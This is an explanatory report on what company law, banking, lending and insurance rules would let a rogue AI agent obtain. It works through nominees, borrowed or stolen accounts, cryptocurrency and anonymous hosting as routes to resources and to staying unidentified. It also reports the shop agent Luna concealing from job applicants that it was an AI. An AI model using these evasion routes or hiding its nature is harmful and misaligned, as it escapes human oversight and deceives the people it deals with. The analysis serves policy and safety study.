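Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. Lawmakers may take it up when they return in January 2027, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

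James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, announced an investigation of Delaware's plan on 26 October, citing potential harm and a lack of transparency, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office was reviewing Comer's letter in late October.

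**Ownership.** An AIC would have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware company such as an LLC. During the trial, only Delaware entities could apply, so a human could own an AIC only through another company. The Delaware General Assembly draft does not allow one AIC to own another, so a circle of ownership could not consist only of AICs. But an ordinary LLC could own an AIC, and nothing in the wording stops that AIC from owning the LLC in return. The draft also doesn't require a human to own the LLC, so Ortiz or Hale could be one step further removed from the AIC.

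A circle of that kind would still need approval from the committee that decides who may take part. The committee's ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware, and applicants could not appeal a refusal. Each applicant would have to name a human contact, disclose the criminal convictions of its key personnel and explain how it would end the test. It would also have to swear that it had the technical and operational ability to terminate the AI agent, which nobody could truthfully swear about a rogue AI.

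The member would have to put in enough cash or near-cash assets to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The Secretary of State would set a minimum, but the draft gives no figure for it, so the burden could be light or heavy. If the minimum were $100,000 and the AIC owed $40,000, the AIC would need more than $140,000 in total assets, with at least $100,000 of that in cash or near-cash. It would also have to be able to pay its debts when due and have enough capital for its type of business. If the AIC fell short, the member would have to add more, and the AIC's creditors could enforce that duty.

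The AI agent would manage the AIC and could bind it to contracts. But the member would sign the AIC's official filings, under penalty of perjury, or authorise somebody else to sign them. Only the member could sue in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. If a supplier kept the AIC's deposit and delivered nothing, the AI could not go to court unless the member agreed. The member could also read all the AIC's records and change the AI's abilities and training.

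An AIC with no members would dissolve, and its operating agreement could not change this. That would block the fourth step of the zero-member technique, which relies on the operating agreement to change the rule. A company that was a member would automatically lose its membership if it dissolved or became bankrupt.

An ordinary LLC with a nominee avoids nearly all of this:

| | AIC under the draft | Ordinary Delaware LLC |
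|---|---|---|
| Permission to exist | A committee has to approve | The state files a short certificate |
| Owner's name in the public certificate | Required | Optional |
| Disclosure that an AI is in charge | In the company's name, in the certificate and to each business partner | The certificate need not mention it |
| Proof of money at the start | Required, for both the AIC and its owner | The certificate need not mention it |
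| Ability to shut down the AI | The owner swears to it | The certificate need not mention it |
| Loss of the last member | The company dissolves, whatever its operating agreement provides | Scholars dispute whether an operating agreement can keep an LLC going |
| Length of life | Up to 24 months of testing, then an orderly end | Until somebody cancels the certificate |

Some other rules in the draft would also make an AIC easier to monitor. The AI would have to make a signed record of each of its actions. The company that owned the AIC would have to keep the test records, including the AI's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the test and show them to the state on request. The registered agent would need a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 clients that were not AICs, so a firm that served only AICs would not qualify.

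In return, an AIC would have a manager whose authority the law recognised, so a supplier would not have to wonder whether a contract with software was valid. The draft also addresses a problem that Bayern left open. Fraud normally requires human intent, so the draft presumes that an AI agent intended whatever an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen as a result of its actions. This presumption would help the victims of an AIC more than it would help the AI.

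The most criticized benefit protects the owner, who would not normally have to pay an adequately funded AIC's debts. Exceptions cover fraud, wilful lawbreaking and business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers this protection too generous. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that another legal scholar, Ann Lipton, doubts it would work as intended. According to WHYY, Patibanda-Sanchez maintains that the aim is to define who bears liability. The protection would do little for an AI with no human owner.

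A rogue AI would therefore have little reason to apply. The AIC suits people who are willing to be identified and want legal certainty, while a rogue AI would gain more from staying unidentified.

### Blockchain companies and personhood bans

Some states already have company forms in which software plays a formal part. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and programs stored on it can run automatically when their conditions are met. In a typical blockchain organisation, people who hold digital tokens vote on proposals and a program carries out the result. Quinn notes that several states recognise businesses of this kind, including Vermont, Wyoming, Tennessee, Utah and New Hampshire.

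Vermont's statute allows an LLC to be governed wholly or partly through blockchain technology. Bayern cites it as evidence that legislators are friendly to companies that take discretion away from human managers. The statute also makes the second step of the zero-member technique safer in Vermont, since a court there could hardly object to an operating agreement merely because it gave decisions to a program. But the fourth step depends on whether a company needs members, which is a separate question from how it makes decisions.

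Token voting might give a rogue AI a more direct way to control an organisation. Casting a vote takes only a private key, which an account-only agent can hold. If the AI bought most of the tokens, the organisation's program would carry out its votes as it would a person's. The law would not necessarily treat the AI as a member, because members are normally persons. If the other token holders ignored its votes or shut it out, it could not ask a court to protect its position. Setting up at least some of these organisations also still involves people. Tennessee, for example, requires at least one member to sign the founding document.

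Utah and Tennessee are also among the four states that ban AI personhood. These bans can coexist with the states' blockchain statutes because the statutes recognise a company, however it makes its decisions, and the bans deny personhood only to the AI itself.

A zero-member LLC falls between them. Read literally, a ban on AI personhood would not apply, because the state would be recognising only the LLC. But the technique is meant to give software most of what a legal person has, so a judge who disliked the result could call the LLC AI personhood under another name. In 2019 Scherer had to rely on definitions, pronouns and the claim that the result was absurd, but a judge in Utah could now also cite a statute banning AI personhood.

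The bans also weaken one of Bayern's replies to the objection that the idea is absurd. Bayern argued that courts could hardly call it absurd while scholars were still debating legal personhood for software and the European Parliament had proposed a special legal status for advanced robots. Four legislatures have since rejected personhood for AI. The bans do not settle how a court in another state would read its own LLC statute, and Delaware's draft would move the law the other way, though only for an AI with an owner who can switch it off.

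The bans do not affect the nominee route. If Mr Hale is the member and manager of Larkspur and signs its papers, a person fills every role for which the law requires one. The AI's legal status could come up only if an official learned that Mr Hale was following its instructions.

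## What does a company add when an AI wants property, contracts or employees?

Owning land, signing a contract that runs for years and putting staff on a payroll all need a legal person on the AI's side. That person can be a company or a human who agrees to act in their own name, so a company is rarely the only way to do it. A company's advantages are that it can outlive the people involved and keeps its assets separate from theirs. How much this matters depends on the size of the purchase and the length of the deal.

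### Land and buildings

Title is legal ownership of land and the buildings on it. A seller passes title by signing and delivering a deed, a document that names the buyer and describes the land. In the United States, the buyer then records the deed at a county office, where anyone can read it. Recording prevents later buyers from claiming they couldn't have known about the sale, but it doesn't create the title. The county doesn't usually check whether the sale was genuine, so buyers often pay a title company to search the records and insure the title.

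A deed transfers land only to someone who can legally own it. If the deed names software as the buyer, the seller still owns the land, and the AI agent that paid can't sue to get its money back.

A false name works no better, since a deed to a person who does not exist is void. Human buyers who use an alias generally do get title, because the alias refers to a real person who can prove it in court. A rogue AI would have no such person. If the deed names a real person who never agreed to anything, such as Dana, whose account was stolen, she is the only possible owner. She can refuse the house, or accept it and sell it.

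Suppose Mr Hale, the nominee from the earlier examples, buys a house in his own name with the agent's money. The deed is valid, so Hale owns the house. Anyone who buys it from him at a fair price, without knowing about the arrangement, can keep it. His creditors can seize it, his wife may claim a share in a divorce, and his heirs will inherit it. A human who had paid for the house would have some protection, because courts in many states presume that the person on the deed holds the land in trust for the person who paid. An AI has no legal rights, so such a trust would not protect it.

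If Larkspur LLC buys the house instead, the deed names a legal person that exists, so the AI doesn't need a false name. Hale's debts or divorce would mostly affect his share in the company, not the house. But Larkspur acts through Hale, so the AI still depends on his loyalty. As manager, he can sign the house over to a stranger as easily as if he owned it himself, and because he is the only member, no one else is entitled to object.

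Title matters less for movable goods such as computers, which have no public register. Whoever holds them can usually keep using them until someone with a better claim appears, and for a rogue AI that might be its developer. Fagan treats an AI as a thing that people can own. When the AI is traceable to its maker, he would settle ownership by accession, the old doctrine that gives the owner of a thing whatever it produces, as the owner of a cow owns the calf. By that reasoning, a firm whose model had escaped might claim the hardware the model had bought. The developer might be the only claimant in court if the invoice named nobody, but if it named a company, the developer would have to argue against another legal person with documents to support its claim.

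### Reporting a home purchase

For 18 days in March 2026, a company that bought an American home without a bank mortgage had to disclose who was behind it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that fights money laundering, made the rule to make home sales more transparent (FinCEN, *Residential Real Estate Rule*). *What Is Going on with FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?* (Granwell and Titens, 2026) explains that a professional at the closing, such as a settlement agent or title insurer, had to file a report with 111 fields, including the buyer's beneficial owners. The rule had no minimum price, and FinCEN expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year.

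A federal judge in Texas vacated the rule on 19 March, holding that Congress had not authorized it. According to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide*, the judge thought the defect too basic for FinCEN to repair and applied the ruling nationwide. Federal courts in Florida and another part of Texas had upheld the rule a month earlier. The government has appealed and filed its opening brief on 17 August, according to Rynoh's *Federal Judge Strikes Down FinCEN's RRE Rule*. Nobody has to file reports while the Texas order stands.

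Even if the government wins, the rule would be a modest obstacle to a rogue AI. It covers sales to companies and trusts, so a house purchase by Larkspur would have to be reported, but Hale could avoid a report by buying the house in his own name. The rule doesn't cover commercial property, such as warehouses and data centres. It also lets the person filing rely on the buyer's written certification of its beneficial owners, unless something suggests that the certification is wrong. A report on Larkspur would probably name Hale, which would give investigators a person to question that they don't have now, but it would not mention the AI.

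The rule took its test of ownership from the Corporate Transparency Act, a federal law meant to create a national register of beneficial owners. The Supreme Court declined in October 2026 to hear two challenges to the Act. By then, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*, the Treasury had severely curtailed the law. For now, a company that pays cash for a house can hold title to it while giving the federal government little information.

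### Contracts that last for years

American courts generally attribute a contract made by software to whoever uses the software, so if Larkspur has authorized an AI to buy servers, the purchase binds Larkspur. The purchase may bind Larkspur even without that authorization, if the company led the seller to reasonably believe that the AI had it.

The seller still has to know whether the AI it is dealing with speaks for Larkspur. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect this to be seriously difficult, because AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. They imagine a householder who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because an agent in the chain used a defence contractor's network, and nobody can establish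 which agent approved this.

One proposed remedy is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. Each act of the company would have to carry a secure digital certificate, and without one the law would not treat the act as the company's. An ordinary LLC has no such system. A careful supplier making a large deal with Larkspur would ask for a human manager's signature and proof of his authority to sign. Most states also require a signed document for a sale of land or a lease longer than a year. The signature can be electronic, but it has to come from somebody the document can bind.

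A company adds much less to short contracts. Fagan describes a newsletter that automatically collects articles, sends them to subscribers and takes payment. It would keep running even if everyone lost track of who owned it. Each subscriber risks only a small sum, and nobody has to make a large investment to do business with it.

A long lease is different because one side usually spends heavily at the start. Suppose a landlord pays $300,000 to fit out a warehouse for a tenant, and adds $2,500 a month to the rent to recover it over ten years. If the tenant vanishes after a year, the landlord has recovered only $30,000. An account-only agent could protect the landlord by paying the whole $300,000 in advance, but the agent would then have no protection if the landlord let the warehouse to somebody else the following month. An enforceable lease reduces the risk for both sides.

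Electricity raises the same problem. A utility that has to build a new line or substation for one customer spends the money before it sells any power, so it commonly asks for minimum payments over several years and some security in case the customer leaves. A buyer of bulk hardware also pays a deposit months before delivery, then relies on the seller for warranty and repairs for years afterwards. A buyer who can't go to court has little recourse if the seller keeps the deposit or ignores the warranty.

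Registering a company does not make it a good tenant. A landlord can sue Larkspur, but will collect nothing if Larkspur owns nothing. Landlords often ask the owner of a new company to guarantee the rent personally, which would make the AI depend on Hale again. Whether Larkspur could build its own credit is a separate question.

Arbel and colleagues think an AI would have a reason to obey the law and honour its contracts if its company could lose assets in a lawsuit, such as the computing power the AI runs on. This works when the company holds most of what the AI cares about. A rogue AI could keep its coins in private wallets and leave little in Larkspur for a court to take, in which case suppliers would be right to ask for a deposit.

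### A thousand chips for three years

Suppose an agent wants the use of 1,000 AI chips for three years. It can rent them by the month, buy them and put them in somebody else's data centre, or buy them and the building too. The sums here use round, assumed prices, since actual prices vary a great deal with the chip and the date:

- renting a chip costs $3 an hour
- buying one, with its share of the servers and network, costs $40,000
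- the chips and their cooling draw 1.5 megawatts, roughly what 1,200 American homes use
- a data centre charges $200 a month for each kilowatt, including the electricity
- a suitable small building costs $15 million, and its owner pays $80 per megawatt-hour for power

Renting for three years (26,280 hours) costs about $78.8 million, or $2.19 million a month. Buying the chips for $40 million and paying $10.8 million for data centre space comes to $50.8 million. If the agent's side owned the building instead, the chips, building and electricity would come to about $58.2 million before staff and repairs, but it would still have the building at the end.

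Whether the agent can rent the chips without a company depends on what it wants them for. Many separate copies of a model can run on chips in different places, so for that purpose the agent could rent five eight-chip machines from each of 25 hosts, paying each host $87,600 a month in advance. If one host cheated, the agent would lose that month's payment to the host and 4% of its capacity. The hard part would be finding 25 hosts willing to take that much cryptocurrency from a customer they couldn't identify.

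A company would make hosting cheaper. Hosts usually charge less to customers who commit to a long term, and a discount of a third would save about $26 million. Hosts offer the discount because they can enforce the commitment, so an anonymous buyer could get it only by paying years in advance, with no way to recover the money.

To train one large model, however, the agent needs all 1,000 chips from one supplier, because they have to exchange data constantly over a fast network. No law requires the customer to be a company, but a supplier committing a whole cluster would want to know who the customer was, and an account-only agent has no good answer.

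Once the agent's side buys the chips, somebody has to own them. If an operator fell out with an anonymous customer, it would still have the customer's $40 million of equipment. Larkspur could ask a court to order the equipment's return. Hale could too if he had bought the chips in his own name, but then he could also sell them and keep the money. Dana had little reason to steal a $300 balance while the agent paid her $50 a week, but no weekly fee would be enough to offset Hale's incentive to take $40 million.

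| Arrangement | Cost over three years | Most the agent could lose if the other side cheats | Does it need a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rental, scattered among 25 hosts | $78.8 million | $87,600 per host | No, but a company could get a lower price |
| Monthly rental, one linked cluster | $78.8 million | $2.19 million | Not by law, but probably in practice |
| Bought chips in a data centre | $50.8 million | $40 million of chips | Yes, unless a human owns the chips |
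| Bought chips in an owned building | $58.2 million, plus staff and repairs | $55 million of chips and building | Yes, unless a human is on the deed |

At these prices, owning the chips saves $28 million over renting them by the month. If rent were $2 an hour, renting would cost $52.6 million and the advantage would almost disappear, not counting what the used chips might sell for. Buying also requires $40 million at the start, whereas renting requires about $2 million and enough income to keep paying. Buying is therefore no help to an agent struggling to earn a few hundred dollars a week.

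The building is the least useful of the four for this purpose, although it most clearly requires a legal person. Its cost makes sense over decades, and getting a power connection could alone take up much of the three years. An agent that planned to stay much longer, or that feared every data centre would eventually turn it away, might find a building more useful.

### Employees and pieceworkers

An employer in the United States has to do a lot of paperwork that someone hiring a person for an afternoon's errand does not. It must get a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service, and the application must name a human who controls the business. It must withhold income tax and social security contributions from wages and pay its own contribution, usually 7.65% of wages. It must also check documents showing that each worker may work in the country. Almost every state requires workers' compensation,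 which insures workers against accidents on the job. A full-time shop assistant on $25 an hour earns $52,000 a year, and the employer's contribution adds about $4,000 before any insurance.

A human can hire employees without forming a company, but an AI agent that has only accounts can't, because it can't owe the taxes or hold the insurance. It can instead pay people by the task, as on RentAHuman, where the median pay was $25 a worker.

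Piecework is cheaper partly because the worker carries the risk. If an employee breaks a leg while making a delivery, workplace accident insurance pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages, and in return the employee usually can't sue the employer. A pieceworker hired by an anonymous agent pays the bills himself and may have nobody to sue.

A rogue AI could get many of the things it wants through piecework. Someone can collect a parcel, photograph a building or plug in a server without becoming an employee, and many data centres will sell an hour of a technician's time. Employees matter for work that needs the same people in the same place every day. An employer can tell its staff when to arrive, how to do the job and what to keep confidential. If the AI gave its pieceworkers such orders, the law in many states would count them as employees whatever the AI called them, and the state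 would look for someone to pay the missing taxes.

A company can also own the copyright in what its workers make. American law treats the employer as the author of what employees write or design as part of their jobs. A freelancer normally keeps the copyright unless he signs it away, and the *Thaler* court reasoned that a machine can't own one. A rogue AI that paid ten freelancers to write software could use the code but couldn't legally stop them from selling it to others. Larkspur could own the code if the freelancers signed the copyright over to it.

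A regular job also attracts people who would never answer an anonymous advertisement for a $25 errand, perhaps because they want steady wages or proof of income to show a landlord. They may not learn that an AI is making the decisions. Criminals already use front companies to hire staff who do not know whom they work for. But a payroll leaves records, and employees can complain to inspectors. Diez explains in *From Hire to Fire* that when AI makes employment decisions without human oversight, both the business using it and the vendor that designed it may face claims for discrimination, wrongful dismissal or negligence, so Larkspur would be an obvious defendant.

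### Andon Market

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, shows how much a capable AI agent can do when a company supplies the legal capacity. The agent, Luna, chooses the stock and hires the staff. Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, tests how AI agents behave when they handle real money. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told the agent to open a store and make a profit.

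Luna did most of the rest. It designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and filled the shelves with books, candles and games. It follows events through security cameras, email and a phone line. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna reported agreeing consignment deals, in which a shop sells goods that still belong to the supplier. Since Luna can't be a party to a contract, the suppliers' agreements were presumably with Andon Labs.

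*This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent, Luna, advertised jobs on Indeed and invited 20 applicants to a phone interview. It sometimes made an offer after about three minutes, and it rejected people with strong computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in a shop. The founders watched without intervening. Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when an applicant asked. According to The Next Web, Luna reasoned that saying so in the advertisement would probably put off good candidates.

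Luna, an AI, operates the shop Andon Market most of the time, but everyone it hired works for Andon Labs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the company guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection, so that nobody's living depends on an AI's judgement alone. Luna owns none of the shop, though it described itself as owning and operating it in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*.

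Humans took part in the shop's first dismissal, in August. By then Luna had hired three people, according to Pirate Wires, and one of them had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before and lost track of it. The Next Web reports that Andon Labs prompted Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Their role is hard to reconcile with what Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told Fortune's editorial director, Kristin Stoller. Lichtenberg reports him saying that AI agents now run real businesses with no human decision-makers.

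Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona has arranged contracts with utilities and suppliers, according to TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee*. Willison (2026) describes how Mona got a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that did not require BankID, the electronic identity Swedes use for official business. The police sent back the first application because Mona had sketched a street it had never seen. Much of the work of running a small business requires no proof of identity from whoever does it, as long as there is a real business to name in the contracts and permits.

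The shop can also stop working when Luna does. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash or a card because nobody had authorized it. After about two weeks of emails and broken payment links, the visitors received two mugs, both broken. The company and its lease still existed while Luna was offline, but the shop could not complete the sale.

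The rent would have made it hard for an LLC with no history to take Andon Labs' place. Leib puts it at about $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the three years. Luna's entire $100,000 would have covered about 13 months' rent. In its first weeks the shop bought roughly $15,000 of stock and sold $2,000 of it, and by August it had still not made a profit. Larkspur could legally have signed the same lease, but a landlord who looked at its finances would probably have asked Hale to guarantee the rent.

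## What does a company add when an AI wants a bank account, credit, insurance or a licence?

Registering Larkspur LLC takes a short certificate, and the state doesn't check whether the company is trustworthy. A bank account, a loan, an insurance policy and many licences are harder to get because someone has to approve each application. A new company has no track record, so the approvers mostly judge the people behind it. An AI agent that controls a registered company can apply for all four, but it will usually need a credible human to get them.

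### Opening a bank account

An American company generally needs a tax number before a bank will open an account. The application for that number must name a human as the "responsible party", which the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* defines as someone who owns or effectively controls the company and manages its money. Larkspur, for example, could not name Fenwick LLC as its responsible party, even if Fenwick owned all of Larkspur.

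The IRS also bars nominees from applying, but it defines a nominee narrowly, as someone who acts for a company during its formation and has little or no control over its assets. If Mr Hale is Larkspur's only member and manager, he has complete legal control of its assets, even though he does whatever the AI asks. He could therefore argue that he meets the definition of a responsible party. An investigator might reply that the AI, rather than any human, effectively controls the company.

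The founder of Bayern's zero-member LLC could get a tax number before withdrawing. But the IRS expects a company to report a new responsible party within 60 days, and this company would have nobody to name. The number is permanent, so the company could keep using it while breaking the reporting rule.

Under the federal Customer Due Diligence Rule, a bank opening an account for a company must identify and verify every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, and also one individual who controls it (FinCEN, *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*).

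Under some ownership structures, nobody meets the ownership test. A company with five equal owners has no one at the 25% threshold, and if Larkspur and Fenwick owned each other, neither would have a human owner. The control test still requires the company to name a human, which a company controlled only by software can't truthfully do.

Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company would not remove this obstacle, because a state cannot change a federal rule. A bank would presumably ask about the company's single member and then whoever controlled that member.

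With Mr Hale behind it, Larkspur would have little trouble opening a bank account. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) lists what a bank asks for: the tax number, the state filing, the operating agreement, photo identification, an email address and details of the owners. The list doesn't include a trading record. A bank that only holds a customer's money has little to lose if the customer fails, so it worries mainly about crime. A new company might well have an account within days of registering.

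Until FinCEN lifted the requirement on 13 February this year, the bank also had to check the owners again each time the company opened another account. Banks must still check a company's owners when it opens its first account with them, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, and again if they learn of facts that cast reasonable doubt on the earlier answers. In November, FinCEN proposed making the change permanent. The American Bankers Association had strongly supported the February order, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale also sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly (*FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026).

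That is probably right for ordinary firms. It also means a founder could pass the checks, leave the company and remain in the bank's records for years. Banks still have to watch for suspicious transactions and update their records when the risk justifies it, but they have little reason to investigate a business that appears honest.

The November proposal is stricter in one respect, because banks identifying a company's owners could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. Some people who pay US tax but can't get a Social Security number have a taxpayer number instead. Comments close on 19 January 2027. Banks had also hoped to compare a company's answers with a federal register of owners, but *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that FinCEN has permanently exempted US businesses from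 reporting to the register.

An agent can also receive and send dollars through Dana's borrowed account. But banks have to understand the purpose of each account, and $200,000 a month from strangers would look odd for a woman with an ordinary salary, while it might look normal for a software company. Money in the company's account would also belong to Larkspur, although Hale, its only member, could still withdraw it.

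An account-only agent can avoid banks by keeping its money in dollar-pegged stablecoins such as USDC, which work well for saving and for paying anyone who accepts them. But most landlords and payroll firms want ordinary dollars, and the large exchanges that convert stablecoins into dollars check their customers' identities. Regulators are not closing this route quickly. In November, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect more identifying information about cross-border payments and extend the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

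### Accounts made for AI agents

Several firms began selling accounts for AI agents in 2026. Meow, a San Francisco startup, announced its service on 8 April. The Miami Herald wrote that the service lets an agent form a company, get a tax number, open a business account and send payments, all from one typed instruction.

A human still has to take part. Arvanaghi, writing for Meow, explains that a company's human owner must enter a Social Security number, photograph a driving licence and take a selfie, which takes about five minutes. Meow deliberately requires this step and tells customers that an AI agent can't be the verified holder of a business account because it is neither a legal owner nor an accountable signer.

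Once the account is open, the agent can prepare payments, but by default it can't send them without human approval, as The Paypers' *Meow Technologies rolls out agentic banking platform for AI agents* also notes. The owner can remove the approval step and can cut off the agent's access at any time. If Hale removed the approval step for Larkspur, the AI could run the account by itself until he intervened.

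Ant International, the global payments arm of China's Ant Group, went a little further in September with a business account that an agent can hold, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors what it does, and the business behind the agent can step in.

In a single week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside AI agents could not move customers' money (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, dozens of times a week. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan cited the danger of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, and that Bank of America wanted humans to approve payments while it worked out who would be liable for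 an agent's mistakes.

The banks also had a commercial motive for the bans, because an assistant could move a customer's idle cash into an account that pays interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay none, and Albu gives an estimate that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. The bans are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the banks think agents are. Banks may not object to agents in general, either. According to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, the hearing record of the Delaware committee behind the draft includes an official's remark that a major investment bank gives AI agents direct access to its trading platforms.

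CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that major banks are detecting agents that log in with customers' own passwords, which breaks the banks' terms of service. That is a problem for an agent that has only an account. Dana's account could attract attention because software was operating it, even if every payment was honest. Meow and Ant, by contrast, expect software to operate their accounts. Permission to use software this way may be the most useful thing a company adds to an agent's banking, more so than the account itself.

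Financial firms are also starting to check the agents. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) quotes an Ant executive who thinks every financial firm should ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" In September, Ant International began working with Visa and Mastercard on a shared way to recognise trusted agents. An agent with a company could answer the second question by naming the company, Larkspur, while an account-only agent would have no truthful answer.

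That answer might not satisfy anyone for long. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) proposes a system in which every machine needs an accountable person or company behind it, and a company's identity is treated as no more certain than the identities of the humans accountable for it. This is a design for future systems, but existing rules on company owners already take a similar approach. A firm that followed the design would trace the agent to Larkspur and then to Hale.

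### Borrowing

A lender wants evidence that it will be repaid, because it is risking its own money. A new company has little such evidence, so it starts with small debts to suppliers or borrows on its owner's credit.

Trade credit is usually the easiest credit to get. A supplier delivers first and gives the customer perhaps 30 days to pay. About 38% of American firms with employees use it regularly, according to the Federal Reserve figures in Coleman Report's *Main Street Monday*.

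Suppose an agent resells computing power that costs $10,000 a month. Without credit, it pays its host on 1 March and collects from its customers on 31 March, so it needs $10,000 to start. If the host bills Larkspur on 31 March and allows 30 days to pay, Larkspur collects from its customers before the bill is due, so it needs almost no money of its own and can spend its savings on something else. But a careful host would probably start a new customer on a credit limit well below $10,000.

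A company can build a credit record by paying its suppliers on time. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses, gives companies a score from 1 to 100 called PAYDEX, and many lenders and suppliers regard 80 as good. Dun & Bradstreet sets no minimum waiting time for a score, according to Credit Strong. A company needs reports from at least two suppliers covering at least three payments, and a report on the first sale alone doesn't count. Larkspur might have a score within a few months. Dun & Bradstreet says a strong record can bring higher supplier limits, better loan and lease terms and cheaper insurance.

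Banks and online lenders usually want more than that. eCredable's *How to Get an 80 PAYDEX Score* lists the requirements as a good score and at least two years in business. An agent that paid every bill on time might build an excellent record in those two years, but that would be too late if it needed $200,000 next month.

Lenders to young firms look at the owner's personal credit instead. In a NerdWallet study (2026), a quarter of approved borrowers had been in business for four years or less, and 78% of those had a personal credit score of 660 or higher. An AI has no personal credit score, so Larkspur would need to use Hale's.

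It would often need his promise to repay as well. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* surveyed 6,525 small firms in autumn 2025. Of the firms with debt, 59% had used a personal guarantee to secure it and 51% had used business assets, so at least a tenth had used both. Among firms that had applied for financing in the previous year, 42% got the full amount and 22% got nothing. The sample was not random, and all the firms had employees, which Larkspur might not have.

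The Federal Reserve Banks' *From zero to one* (2025) offers a closer comparison because it covers firms without employees. Lenders turned down 50% of the younger firms that planned to start hiring and 34% of firms with no such plans. These applicants had human owners, so a company without one would presumably be turned down more often.

US government-backed loans depend heavily on the company's owner. The Small Business Administration (SBA) guarantees part of a bank's loan to a small firm, and anyone who owns at least 20% of the firm generally has to guarantee the loan too, under the eCFR's *§ 120.160 Loan conditions*. Start-ups often have to put in 10% themselves, according to Live Oak Bank, and the rules also cover where that money may come from. If Larkspur bought a $600,000 building this way, it might need $60,000 in cash and Hale's personal guarantee for the other $540,000. The AI could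 supply the $60,000, but somebody would have to explain its source. Hale might well refuse to give the guarantee if he were only lending his name for a modest fee, because if the business failed, the bank could pursue him for whatever the building's sale didn't cover.

A zero-member LLC would have no 20% owner to guarantee the loan, but the same regulation lets the SBA or the lender ask other people for a guarantee, regardless of their stake in the company.

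Larkspur has a better chance if it already owns something valuable. Suppose it wants the $40 million of chips from the earlier example, and a lender agrees to advance half the price and take the chips if Larkspur doesn't pay. The AI then needs only $20 million of its own. Larkspur can make this deal because it can own the chips, and the lender has less reason to care about Hale's salary. The lender would still check who was behind the company, and might want a guarantee because chips lose value quickly.

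An account-only agent can borrow from blockchain lending programs that don't check identity, but it must first deposit cryptocurrency worth more than the loan. For example, it might deposit $15,000 of coins and borrow $10,000 in stablecoins. If the program sells the deposit once the loan reaches 80% of the deposit's value, a price fall of about 17%, to $12,500, would trigger the sale.

Such a loan gives the agent dollars without making it sell its coins, which is useful if it expects their price to rise. It doesn't give the agent more money than it started with. Ordinary credit lets a borrower spend money it hasn't earned yet, because the lender can sue if it isn't repaid.

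### Insurance

A new company can often buy basic liability insurance on its first day. The insurer asks mainly about the business, including what it does, where it operates, how much it expects to sell and whether it has made claims before. Most new firms have made none, so an empty record doesn't count against them. Insurers ask more about the people in charge when a policy covers theft by staff or mistakes by managers.

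Larkspur may need insurance to rent space or borrow money, even if it doesn't want cover against accidents for its own sake. Commercial landlords commonly require tenants to carry liability insurance, often $1 million or more, and to prove it before they move in. Many data centres ask the same of customers who install their own machines. Lenders want insurance on any collateral they might have to seize, and the SBA requires hazard insurance on collateral for loans above $500,000, which would include the $540,000 loan in the earlier example.

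When something goes wrong, the insurer can usually cancel the policy as if it had never existed if the applicant gave a false answer on a point that mattered. In New York, a false answer matters if the insurer would have refused the policy had it known the truth. Some other states also require that the applicant meant to deceive, or that the false answer hid an increased risk.

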